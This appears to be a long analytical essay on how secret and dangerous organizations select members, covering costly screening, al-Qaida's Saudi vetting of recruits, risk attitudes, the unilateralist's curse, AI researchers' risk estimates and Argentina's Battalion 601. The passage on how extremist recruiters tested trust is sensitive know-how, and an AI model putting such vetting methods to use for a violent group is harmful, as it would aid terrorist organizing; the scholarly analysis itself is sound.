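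An example with invented numbers illustrates Prendergast's reasoning. Suppose that half of all taxpayers cheat, and that a cheat loses 10 if investigated and an honest taxpayer loses 4. A lazy inspector makes the right decision about each taxpayer half the time, and a diligent one always does. Diligence raises a cheat's chance of investigation from 50% to 100%, an average loss of 5, and lowers an honest taxpayer's from 50% to zero, an average gain of 2. Taxpayers therefore lose an average of 1.5 from diligence, so an inspector who sympathizes with them has a reason to be lazy, and one who dislikes them has a reason to work. The reverse is true of heart surgery, because patients want a bypass only if they need one, so a sympathetic doctor tries harder to find out whether they do.

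Organizations find it difficult to recruit people with the right ideological commitments. According to a 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, if potential applicants disagree enough about what an agency should do, the agency ends up with both the people its leaders most want and those they least want, while people with moderate views don't apply. According to the same draft, stronger financial incentives make each employee work harder but also attract people motivated by money.

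The agencies Prendergast describes can learn of mistakes through complaints, a safeguard that secret agencies often lack. A citizen wrongly refused a benefit complains, just as a shopper given too little change does, and the complaint brings in a supervisor who can overturn the decision. The people affected by a secret program may not know that it exists. If its staff are hostile or indifferent to them, mistakes at their expense may never be discovered.

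### The economics of sacrifice

Recruits can easily claim to be committed, so many groups ask them to make a sacrifice. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, set out to explain why religious groups with strange rules and apparently wasteful demands survive, without assuming that their members are irrational. The benefits of such a group depend on how much its members contribute. A free-rider, who enjoys the mutual aid and company but contributes little, makes the group worse for everyone else, and strange demands can keep such people out.

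*Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (Berman and Laitin, 2008) explains how groups use prohibitions and sacrifices to secure committed members. Prohibitions, such as dietary rules or a ban on driving on the Sabbath, make life outside the group less rewarding, so members spend more time inside it. Sacrifices destroy something of value. Years spent in a seminary that teaches no marketable skill are a sacrifice of time, and someone who could have earned a good wage gives up more.

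Sacrifices are the basis of costly screening, which means demanding something that only committed recruits are willing to give up. Let G be what membership is worth to a person and k what an hour of sacrifice costs that person. A demand for S hours keeps the committed recruit and deters the opportunist if:

G(opportunist) / k(opportunist) < S ≤ G(committed) / k(committed)

The demand has to deter the opportunist but still be worth meeting for the committed recruit. In the invented cases below, k is the hourly wage each person could earn elsewhere.

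| Case | Committed: G, k | Opportunist: G, k | Demands that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist has better outside work | 900, 10 | 1,200, 30 | More than 40 hours, up to 90 |
| Membership becomes worth 600 more to both | 1,500, 10 | 1,800, 30 | More than 60 hours, up to 150 |
| Both have the same outside work | 900, 10 | 1,200, 10 | None |

In the first case, the opportunist wants to join more than the committed recruit does, but the screen still works because each hour is three times as burdensome for him. The best demand is just over 40 hours, since any more would be wasted. In the last case, keeping the opportunist out would take more than 120 hours, but the committed recruit would leave at 90.

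Willingness to make a sacrifice is an imperfect test of a recruit's belief because, as Berman and Laitin acknowledge, it may only signal poor prospects elsewhere. A recruit with few alternatives gives up little, whatever he thinks of the cause. Similarly, officers with stalled careers could have reasons other than ideology to serve in Argentina's secret police. The sacrifice may also create the poor prospects, as Berman and Laitin note of Taliban recruits who spent their youth in seminaries. This makes selection and socialization hard to separate even in the theory.

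One experiment, described in an account published by Oxford University Press (2013), tested the effect of sacrifice without religion. Players could keep their money or contribute it to a group, where it was multiplied for the benefit of all members. They also chose which kind of group to join. In the "high sacrifice" groups, each dollar a player kept was worth only 55 cents. The sacrifice worked partly by deterring free-riders, who tended to avoid these groups, and partly by giving those who did join less reason to keep their money.

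### Loyalty in violent groups

Berman and Laitin extended Iannaccone's model to groups in which a single traitor can ruin an operation. One of their examples is a militia that guards a trade route with a man at each checkpoint. If all stay loyal, they share the value of the convoy. Any one of them could instead steal the cargo, but he would lose his place in the group and the services it provides.

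The model is easiest to follow if everything has a price. Let ten men guard a convoy worth B, let belonging to the group be worth 100 to each of them, and let w be what a defector could earn elsewhere. A man stays loyal if:

B/10 + 100 ≥ B + w

When members' outside prospects (w) are worth 10, the group can trust them with a convoy worth up to 100. When w is 55, the limit falls to 50. If the group offers better schools and clinics, raising the value of belonging to 145, members with w at 10 will guard a convoy worth 150. The same arithmetic applies to a bomb plot, where the government can offer any plotter a reward for informing. Berman and Laitin use this reasoning to explain how the inexperienced Taliban secured roads that veteran warlords could not.

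Berman and Laitin's evidence comes from attacks in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon. Religious groups that also provided social services were more lethal than other groups, whatever the type of attack, and used suicide attacks more often and more effectively than secular groups. Hamas and Hezbollah, which run such services, were deadlier in their suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which does not, though all three have similar theologies of armed struggle. Belief alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the difference. In interviews that Berman and Laitin cite, none of the Palestinians who had attempted suicide attacks gave religion or rewards in the afterlife as the main motive. The published version of their paper concludes that such groups find it easier to recruit volunteers than to keep other operatives from defecting.

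However, the comparison involves only a handful of organizations, which differ in much besides their clinics, including size, money and foreign backing. Berman and Laitin also observed attacks rather than loyalty, and a group may kill more people either because its members don't inform on each other or because it has better explosives.

Money can undo the screening. In the second row of the sacrifice table, membership becomes more valuable to everyone, so asking for 50 hours no longer keeps opportunists out, because they would give up time worth 1,500 to them for membership worth 1,800. Weinstein (2005), in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, argues that this happens to rebel groups with access to natural resources or other wealth. They can offer quick rewards, which attract many opportunists with little commitment to the group's long-term goals. Poorer groups have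 to recruit on promises and shared identity, which appeal to fewer but more committed people. His book *Inside Rebellion* adds that some groups screen recruits through existing social networks while others admit anyone who wants to join. Gates (2002), in *Recruitment and Allegiance*, offers a related model in which a rebel group's ideology, ethnic make-up and area of operation affect whom it can recruit and keep.

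Wealth need not have this effect if the group raises its demands to match. Berman and Laitin summarize Berman's earlier finding that subsidies to Ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities in Israel coincided with much greater sacrifices by members, including more than ten additional years of full-time seminary study. A rich organization can have committed members, but only if it turns down many of the people its money attracts.

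### How al-Qaida's Saudi recruiters judged trust

An informer is harder to keep out than an opportunist. Because the police pay him to join, he may gain more from membership than any believer and be willing to give up almost any amount of time. Recruiters need signs that are easy for a real supporter to show but very hard to fake. Hegghammer studied how QAP's recruiters looked for such signs, using the group's own magazines, films and biographies of dead members, and press interviews with captured ones. He assembled a list of 260 people and a core sample of the 69 most active and best known.

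The group ran websites and published two online magazines, but Hegghammer found no case in which it recruited anyone over the internet, and its leaders publicly apologized for being unable to accept offers to join that arrived online. Anyone can declare support online, and a recruiter can't check whether they mean it. Recruiters also gave up on mosques in late 2002, when the police began to watch mosques more closely. Instead, they met people at private gatherings of war veterans and at lectures in the homes of radical preachers, where a newcomer needed a connection to get in and an impostor risked being hurt by the people around him.

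Fighting abroad was the best sign of commitment. At least 38 of the 69 core members (55%) had done it, giving up savings and job prospects and risking their liberty. Veterans had no badge or handshake to identify them, so recruiters steered the conversation toward the wars. A real veteran knew the names of people and places that no newspaper had printed, could describe weapons that were used in the Afghan camps but that Saudi forces didn't have, and knew the hymns and poems that fighters sang and recited there. An informer might learn some of this but would struggle to learn it all. Someone who had never fought could get in if a veteran vouched for him. It helped if he had a good excuse, such as his age, and had raised money or produced propaganda instead.

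Recruits then faced riskier tests, in which they hid wanted men in the family home, lent them cars or phones, or stole for the group. Most believed that the police would torture them if they were caught, so few would have taken such risks lightly. The last stage was a residential training camp, where the physical demands were modest and the leaders watched for emotional involvement. Weeping during prayer or recitation counted in a recruit's favor, since it is hard to fake and is admired in Saudi culture.

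Some of the recruiters' preferences were less rational. South Asians and non-Saudi Arabs together make up about a quarter of Saudi Arabia's residents, but the 260 included no South Asians and only 12 non-Saudi Arabs. Hegghammer attributes this partly to the difficulty of checking a foreigner's background and partly to prejudice. Recruiting through trusted acquaintances tends to bring in people who resemble existing members, as attraction-selection-attrition theory predicts. Here, though, the cause was fear of the police as much as liking for similar people.

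Hegghammer acknowledges most of the study's gaps. None of the recruiters left an account of how they chose recruits, the group's biographies glorify their subjects, and the Saudi government arranged the televised interviews to discredit the group. No list exists of the people QAP turned away. The 55% figure comes from the best-known fighters, and experienced men may have become well known because they were useful in battle. The figure is therefore strong evidence that the group contained many veterans, but weaker evidence that recruiters chose them because they could be trusted.

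### Engineers in extremist groups

A secret technical project needs people with technical training, so it would matter if such people were unusually open to some kinds of ideological commitment. Hegghammer cites *Engineers of jihad*, a 2007 working paper by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, for the finding that engineers are overrepresented in jihadi groups. There are several possible explanations for this overrepresentation.

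Recruiters may want people who can build bombs. In that case engineers should be common in any violent group that uses explosives, whatever its ideology, and they should mostly do technical work. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which used scientists to make nerve gas, would fit this explanation. Or engineers may join because they can't find jobs that match their education, so they give up less by joining, as people with low outside wages do in the club model. If so, engineers should be less overrepresented where they are in demand.

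A third possibility is that people who like order and definite answers are drawn both to engineering and to ideologies that promise them. If so, engineers should be common in some extremist movements and rare in others that need bombs just as much, and they should also be common among nonviolent sympathizers. To find out whether the training itself encourages this way of thinking, a researcher would have to test students before and after their degrees. Friendship alone could also produce the pattern. Hegghammer describes a study by Donatella Della Porta which found that most recruits to Italian left-wing terrorism in the 1970s already had friends in the organization, so a few engineers who joined early might have brought in their classmates.

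We can't tell from engineers' overrepresentation which of these explanations is right, and we can learn very little from it about engineers in general. If one engineer in 100,000 joined a violent group, compared with one in 500,000 other people, engineers would be overrepresented by a factor of five, but 99,999 of every 100,000 would not have joined. A recruiter who took an engineering degree as a sign of commitment would nearly always be wrong.

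### Commitment and unwelcome news

None of these studies followed individual recruits to find out whether the more committed ones worked harder, kept more secrets or stayed longer. The case that commitment helps rests on models, research on hospital bonuses and the records of a few violent groups. There is even less evidence that commitment does harm, although the theory gives reasons to expect some.

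Besley and Ghatak show why people who joined for a mission are hard to redirect. When workers have no good outside offers and V is larger than m, the employer's expected profit is (V + m)²/4, less the fixed wage, so a change raises profit only if it raises the sum of V and m. In the earlier project, V was 0.6 and m was 0.3. Suppose a new plan would raise V to 0.7, but the staff dislike it and m falls to 0.1. The sum drops from 0.9 to 0.8, so a sensible employer drops the plan. If the staff cared only about money, the employer would go ahead. The employer could eventually replace the believers with people who prefer the new plan, but its workforce would be demoralized in the meantime. If the change is a pause or a costly precaution, its effect on m depends largely on whether the staff see it as part of doing the job properly or as a betrayal of the cause.

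Committed staff probably respond to a hazard differently depending on who or what it threatens. An engineer who badly wants a rocket to fly has a strong reason to report a cracked fuel line. If the exhaust is poisoning a village downwind, his wish for a successful launch gives him no additional reason to speak up and may give him a reason to keep quiet. Evidence that the rocket should never fly is the hardest for him to accept, because it would take away what he values in the job. None of the studies above measured how staff respond to any of these three kinds of problem.

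Recruiters for clandestine groups don't appear to look for people who would raise such doubts. Hegghammer reports one jihadi manual's list of fourteen desirable qualities in a member. The list includes truthfulness and prudence, which would help in reporting a danger, but also obedience and the ability to keep secrets. It doesn't include a willingness to disagree. A recruit who passes a test of trust by hiding a wanted man or stealing for the group also gives himself a reason never to go to the authorities, even if he later decides that the group is about to do something terrible.

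## Risk appetite and optimism about the danger

Risk appetite is a willingness to accept a chance of serious loss for a possible gain. Most of al-Qaida's Saudi recruits needed a lot of it to hide wanted men, because they expected the police to torture them if they were discovered. A man who was optimistic about the danger might have hidden the same fugitives because he thought the police would never come. He would look just as brave to a recruiter but would need little risk appetite.

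After joining, an optimist who sees evidence that the danger is greater than he thought may leave or demand precautions. Someone who already knew the danger and accepted it has no new reason to do either.

### Prosecution, disgrace and injury

Secret or contested work can lead to prosecution if it is illegal, disgrace if it becomes public, and injury if it involves dangerous materials. Cautious people tend to avoid a small chance of a very large loss, even when the pay more than makes up for it on average.

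Suppose that an ordinary job is worth 100 to a worker. A covert project offers 130, but there is a 20% chance of prosecution, which would leave the worker with 10. The average outcome is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 10 = 106, so someone who cares only about averages joins. Economists often represent caution by assuming that each extra franc matters less than the one before. One simple way to do this is to average the square roots of the outcomes and then square the result:

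(0.8 × √130 + 0.2 × √10)² ≈ 95

The cautious worker values the project at 95 and takes the ordinary job. If he believed the chance of prosecution was only 10%, he would value the project at 112 and join.

| Worker (invented figures) | Believed chance of prosecution | Value of the project | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, well informed | 20% | 95 | Refuses |
| Indifferent to risk, well informed | 20% | 106 | Joins |
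| Cautious, optimistic | 10% | 112 | Joins |

An employer can weaken this filter by paying more or reducing the risk. A government may be able to promise its staff legal protection, which a private group breaking the law cannot do.

No known study measures how the threat of prosecution changes who applies to secret employers. There is more research on physical danger. *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting* (Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues, 2006) cites several studies that found higher wages in jobs with more accidents and deaths. It also cites a 2004 study by DeLeire and Levy, which found that people who were the main carers in their families tended to work in occupations with a lower risk of death. But this may be because carers have more to lose, whatever their temperament.

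### Risk attitudes and job choice

Bonin and colleagues studied financial risk, using a large German survey that in 2004 asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They measured an occupation's earnings risk by how much its workers' pay varied after accounting for schooling, experience and time with the employer. Among about 3,600 men working full-time, those more willing to take risks tended to be in occupations with riskier earnings. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for education, pay and other factors, and also appeared among women.

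Bonin and colleagues found that the link between boldness and risky work was strongest among men in the middle of their working lives, and not statistically significant among the least or most experienced quarter. If risky jobs made people bolder, the link should be strongest among those who had worked longest. They suggest that people need time to learn about their talents and the labor market before they find work that suits their attitude to risk. If so, people recruited straight from university may be less well matched to an organization's risks than those hired in mid-career.

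Dohmen and Falk (2011), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, measured risk appetite and optimism in a laboratory experiment. Participants solved multiplication problems for ten minutes and could choose between a fixed payment of 400 points and variable pay. Some were offered a piece rate for each correct answer as the variable option, and others a tournament against one opponent that paid the winner 1,300 points and the loser nothing.

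Each additional point on the 0-to-10 risk scale made participants 5.3 percentage points more likely to choose the piece rate and 8.7 points more likely to choose the tournament. Among participants with equal ability and the same attitude to risk, optimism also raised the chance of entering the tournament, by about 3 points for each place higher they believed they ranked, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.076). Optimism made no detectable difference to the choice of a piece rate, where pay did not depend on other people's performance.

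Risk appetite mattered most for people who found the choice difficult. Among participants who took longer than the median time to decide, each extra point on the risk-appetite scale raised the chance of entering the tournament by 12.3 percentage points. Among those who decided quickly, the choice depended on ability and beliefs about rank, and risk appetite had no significant effect. By analogy, the threat of prosecution may do little to deter a scientist who badly wants to work on a secret project, but more to deter one who is undecided.

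Selection for risk appetite can also change the mix of men and women in a workforce. In Dohmen and Falk's experiment, 69.8% of men but only 46.4% of women chose variable pay, and the gap was no longer significant after controlling for productivity and attitudes to risk.

#### Different kinds of risk

These results concern money, and a person's willingness to take risks can differ between money, health, law and ethics. A trader who gambles his savings may never break the speed limit. A general score is still informative, as Bonin and colleagues cite research in which the same survey question helped to predict smoking and traffic offences as well as investment choices. But the score would be a poor guide to whether a particular recruit would break the law for an employer.

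It is even less clear that the score applies when other people bear the danger, because participants in the experiment risked only their own earnings. Someone willing to go to prison for a cause may be careful about strangers' safety, and someone who avoids any risk to his own career may not worry about a leak that affects only the next town. Research on personality and workplace accidents is closer to this problem than research on pay.

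#### Security and routine

Many secret organizations are government bureaucracies, which may attract people who want a steady salary, a pension and predictable work. In the German data, public-sector jobs had lower earnings risk than private ones, and attitudes to risk did not predict which occupations people held within the public sector. Dohmen and Falk expect that introducing variable pay in the public sector would make existing staff less satisfied, because they chose jobs with fixed pay.

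Neither study covered secret agencies, but both give reason to doubt that such agencies are full of risk-takers. If the state protects its employees from prosecution and secrecy protects them from disgrace, the work may look safer than a job in a private company. An illegal project run by a small private group would offer none of this security, so it would probably attract different people.

Cautious employees may be good at following safety procedures, but they may also be unwilling to risk their pensions by reporting a superior's mistake. Their caution could therefore make an agency safer in its routine work but slower to admit that something has gone wrong.

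### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone had the same attitude to risk, people would still disagree about how large a danger was. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported some in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

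In the model, each of N people estimates the value of a project, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If the project is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, then:

P(someone goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16%. The chance that someone goes ahead is 16% with one person, 50% with four and 82% with ten. The project goes ahead because the decision depends on the most favorable estimate, even though nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates are right on average. A similar problem, the winner's curse, affects auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

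#### Selection on beliefs among recruits

Bostrom and colleagues wrote about deciding whether to start a project, but similar reasoning applies to deciding whether to join one. In a hypothetical pool of qualified people, individual estimates of the chance that a project will end in disaster are normally distributed, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. People join only if their own estimate is below 20%.

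Since 20% is one standard deviation below the mean, about 16% of the pool joins. The average estimate among those who join is:

30 − 10 × (0.242 / 0.159) ≈ 15

Here 0.242 is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation from its center, and 0.159 is the share of the area under the curve beyond that point. The staff's average estimate is therefore about 15%, half the pool's. The table gives the results for other cut-offs.

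| People join if their estimate is below | Share who join | Average estimate among those who join |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31% | 19% |
| 20% | 16% | 15% |
| 15% | 7% | 11% |

Everyone in a given row tolerates the same level of danger, so the staff differ from the pool only in how likely they think disaster is. Whether the staff are wrong depends on the true chance of disaster. If it is 30%, they underestimate it by half, but if it is 15%, they are right and the people who stayed away overestimated it.

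The effect also depends on how much people disagree. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, only about 2% of the pool would have an estimate below 20%, and the project might struggle to fill its posts.

A poll of the staff would not reveal this. In the original example, 84% of the pool put the chance of disaster at 20% or more, but nobody on the staff does. Bostrom and colleagues recognize a similar weakness in one of their remedies, a majority vote among everyone able to carry out a project. People who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so its supporters would be overrepresented in the vote.

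Another remedy is for each person to allow for the possibility of being the most optimistic. In one version of the model, two people do best if each acts only when their estimate of the project's value is above 0.54, rather than above zero. With four people, the cut-off rises to 1. A recruit could apply the same reasoning: if he knew that most qualified people had refused the job because they thought it too dangerous, he should suspect that he had underestimated the danger. In a secret project, he probably can't find out how many people refused or why, and he can't discuss his estimate with outsiders.

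#### Objections to the curse

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but points out that institutions often stop individual errors from doing much harm. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect those effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three. Rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on people's models and tend to differ widely. A covert project also avoids many of the outside checks that make the drug researcher's optimism harmless.

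*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more critical, arguing that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that people who do so anyway, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, have often done great good. These examples fit the model poorly, since it describes people who all want the common good and disagree only about how to achieve it. Still, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support a rule of deferring to the group. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong.

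An employee who exposes a secret project also acts alone, so the curse applies to leaks too. If each of 100 employees independently had a 1% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. If the project hired less worried people who were half as likely to expose it, that chance would fall to 39%. Leaders who want secrecy therefore have a reason to prefer optimists, even if they don't care whether the optimists are right.

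### Risk estimates among AI researchers

If optimism determines who works on advanced AI, staff at the companies that build the most capable systems should think the technology is safer than other researchers do. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 allows this comparison.

As a rough baseline for the wider field, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in December 2024 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,489 respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The group's 2023 survey asked three differently worded questions and got medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the later figure is not clear evidence of growing concern.

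*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a larger survey of more than 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government. The survey asked what worried them most, and the center concluded that existential threats were not their main concern. The answers don't show how likely the researchers think an existential catastrophe is, and "industry" includes far more than the frontier laboratories.

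Respondents to such surveys are also self-selected. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he objected to its focus on existential risk, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Self-selection can push estimates up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a public event on the subject put the risk between 40% and 60%. Differences in wording and timing may explain part of the gap between this estimate and the researchers' answers.

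Some people may also be optimistic because they know little about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may have worried the others, or worried people may have been more likely to study it. Either way, an employer looking for recruits who aren't worried could find skilled engineers who had never examined the danger closely.

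#### Staff who see the danger and stay

Some employees of AI laboratories have said publicly that they think the danger is serious. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of its alignment science team, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for a way to slow development, as Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

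These people chose to speak or sign, so their views can't show what the average employee thinks. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that published interviews with 12 current and former staff of three laboratories, acknowledges the same limitation. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more but said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed no one else would act responsibly.

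For such people, the decision to join depends on how much they think their own laboratory changes the danger. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 40% if a rival builds the technology first, and at 30% if his own employer does, has a reason to join even though he thinks the danger is very large. Recruitment would then favor people who are unusually confident in their employer, and a survey that asked only about the overall risk could miss this optimism.

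*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a survey that asked national security specialists separately how large they thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was and how much risk they would tolerate for the sake of American AI leadership. A majority rated the risk at or above what they would tolerate. The survey covered only 111 people and asked about national policy, not about whether they would join a project. But a government might recruit for a covert AI project from a similar group, and the specialists still willing to go ahead could include both people who thought the danger was small and people prepared to accept a large one.

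## Whom secret organizations take: stalled careers and records of misconduct

Some people join a secret organization because they have few prospects elsewhere, whatever they think of its mission or its dangers. In the acceptance model, these people have a low outside option, so they may take a job that others with the same scruples would refuse. An employer that struggles to find willing recruits may also hire people whom other employers have dismissed for misconduct.

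### Promotion in the Argentine army

The most detailed evidence on stalled careers concerns Intelligence Battalion 601, the most powerful secret police unit of Argentina's last dictatorship. Between 1975 and 1983, it directed the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of people the army suspected of subversion. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2019), the political scientists Scharpf and Gläßel compared the battalion's officers with the rest of the army's officer corps.

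The Argentine army had an up-or-out promotion system. Each rank had fewer posts than the one below, and officers repeatedly passed over for promotion faced forced retirement. Cadets who finished near the top of their class at the officer academy were much more likely to become generals, while most of those near the bottom had to leave as midlevel officers, without the management training that civilian employers valued.

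Scharpf and Gläßel argue that this system gave weak officers a reason to volunteer for work that strong officers avoided. Torturing and killing civilians is distressing and socially stigmatized, and an officer who expects to become a general has no need to do it. An officer facing early retirement can use it to show his loyalty, and he faces less competition because the best officers stay away.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a posting to the battalion is worth 60 to any officer after allowing for effort, and that moral discomfort lowers that value by 20, to 40. An officer whose regular career is worth 70 refuses the posting, and one whose regular career is worth 25 accepts it, although both think the work equally wrong. A unit can therefore fill up with people willing to do terrible things without selecting for low moral aversion.

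The battalion was a good place to test this idea because officers could move in and out of it easily. Every year, soldiers could state where they wanted to serve, and the general staff decided. A former agent told Scharpf and Gläßel that the battalion had no specific entry requirements. Most of its officers held junior ranks. They stayed for almost three years on average, and many then returned to regular units.

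### Who served in Battalion 601

The data cover all 4,287 officers who graduated from the academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 (3.5%) served in the battalion. Scharpf and Gläßel measured each officer's early performance by his place in his own graduating class:

graduation rank = (place − 1) / (class size − 1) × 100

The best graduate in a class scores 0 and the worst scores 100. An officer who came 76th out of 151 scores 75/150 × 100 = 50. The measure compares officers only with their classmates, so changes in academic standards between years don't affect it. Academic results and military leadership made up about 80% of the final grade, and athletics and discipline made up the rest.

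Officers with worse graduation ranks were more likely to serve. For an otherwise average infantry officer, the predicted chance rose from 0.025 for the top graduate to 0.09 for the bottom one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.02 to 0.04 for the top graduate and 0.05 to 0.14 for the bottom one. Scharpf and Gläßel call this a 360% increase, but 0.09 is 3.6 times 0.025, which is a 260% increase.

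A rough calculation from their estimates suggests that, if graduation rank alone affected who served, about two-thirds of the battalion's members would come from the bottom half of their classes and one-third, or around 50 officers, from the top half. Weak graduates were clearly overrepresented, but about 91% of officers at the very bottom of their class would never have served in the battalion.

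### Testing the career explanation

Low-ranked graduates might have joined the battalion for reasons unrelated to promotion, so Scharpf and Gläßel tested each step of their argument. They began with the threat of retirement, comparing officers who stayed in the regular army, retired or served in the battalion. Officers with worse graduation ranks were more likely to retire and also more likely to serve in the battalion. They were also much less likely to attend the advanced schools that led to senior posts. These results support the claim that weak officers had poor prospects in the regular army.

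To find out whether serving in the battalion helped officers' careers, Scharpf and Gläßel matched its members with other officers from the same classes who had similar graduation ranks. Members served about 16 months longer in the army and retired at higher ranks, with better pay and pensions. According to the researchers' summary of the study, the officers with the worst early records gained the most.

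The difference in length of service may be partly an artifact. An officer could join the battalion only if he was still in the army in 1975 or later. If some of the matched officers had left by then, membership would seem to lengthen service even if the battalion did nothing for its members' careers. But the fall of the dictatorship in 1983 cut short the careers of several officers involved in repression, which would make the estimate too low.

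Scharpf and Gläßel then looked at where new members worked. The battalion had departments for counterespionage and logistics, and a third, Central Reunión, ran the task forces that kidnapped people. In the battalion's first five years, low-ranked graduates were more likely than higher-ranked ones to start in Central Reunión. This fits the idea that leaders gave the most repugnant work to the officers who most needed to prove themselves. This explanation assumes that the leaders chose these postings and that recruits did not know enough about the departments to ask for a particular one. Leaders may also simply have preferred to put their better-educated officers in desk jobs.

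In the last test, graduation rank did not significantly predict promotion within the battalion, although it mattered a great deal in the rest of the army. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that superiors who had joined to rescue their own careers preferred subordinates who would not overtake them. But the battalion had only 152 members, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

None of these tests shows who asked to join, because the records list only who served. Regular commanders may have been glad to part with their weakest officers, and the general staff may have kept the strongest ones for other duties. The study establishes that weak graduates entered more often, but not how much of this was attraction and how much was selection, in the terms of attraction-selection-attrition theory.

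### Careers and ideology

Scharpf and Gläßel conclude that career concerns were the main motive for joining, but their results don't rule out other motives. The table shows three estimates from their model with the most controls, converted into odds.

| Comparison between officers | Odds of serving multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the class, compared with the top | 3.7 |
| Trained entirely under military governments, compared with entirely under civilian ones | 2.0 |
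| In the infantry, compared with branches other than the infantry and cavalry | 1.7 |

The model implies that an infantry officer who trained entirely under military rule had about 3.3 times the odds of an officer with neither characteristic. That difference in odds is nearly as large as the one between officers at the top and bottom of a class.

Training under a military government and service in the infantry may both reflect ideology. Scharpf and Gläßel use the first as an indicator of exposure to counterrevolutionary teaching, which could have shaped what cadets believed. They also report that nationalist officers from poorer families mostly served in the infantry. They interpret the infantry result to mean that officers without influential connections were more willing to join, but nationalism would explain it equally well, and nobody asked the officers what they believed.

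The models also give little indication of whether a particular officer joined the secret police, even when they include his graduation rank, branch, age and training. Their pseudo R-squared, a measure of how much better a model fits the data than one with no explanatory variables, is 0.02 with graduation rank alone and 0.04 with all the controls. Values this low are common when an outcome is rare, and they don't rule out a real effect of graduation rank.

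A shared ideology could also have mattered without showing up in the comparison. The military leadership saw the left-wing insurgents as part of a Soviet-backed attempt to take over the country. If nearly every officer agreed, ideology could not distinguish those who joined from those who didn't, but either group might have found the work unacceptable without it. The study explains why some officers joined and their colleagues did not, but not what would have happened if officers in the same promotion system had thought the campaign was wrong.

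Motives can also change after people join, and a man who enters to save his career has good reason to act like a believer. Scharpf and Gläßel quote a former Romanian interior minister who admitted that his agents had little training or general knowledge, but thought that their "powerful revolutionary enthusiasm" made up for it. An observer could not easily tell whether such agents acted from conviction or ambition. Al-Qaida's recruiters in Saudi Arabia looked for signs of belief that were hard to fake, but a regime that controls promotions may not need to know which motive its recruits have.

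### The book and its critics

In *Making a Career in Dictatorship* (Oxford University Press, February 2026), Scharpf and Gläßel extend the argument to Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia. They describe two ways officials respond to stalled careers. "Detouring" means serving in a repressive unit to regain the leader's favor, as in Argentina. "Forcing" means joining a coup in the hope of doing better under a new leader.

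This complicates the original theory, because a stalled career doesn't guarantee loyalty if the same pressure can lead an officer either to torture for a ruler or to overthrow him. Rulers have to make repressive work more attractive than a coup by offering promotions and protection that the officer believes he will receive.

Accounts of the book differ on how far it rules out ideology. The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) attributes repression to career pressure, "not ideology". The Hertie School's announcement, *Making a career in dictatorship* (2026), credits career incentives and institutions "rather than ideology alone", which is closer to what the Argentine data can support.

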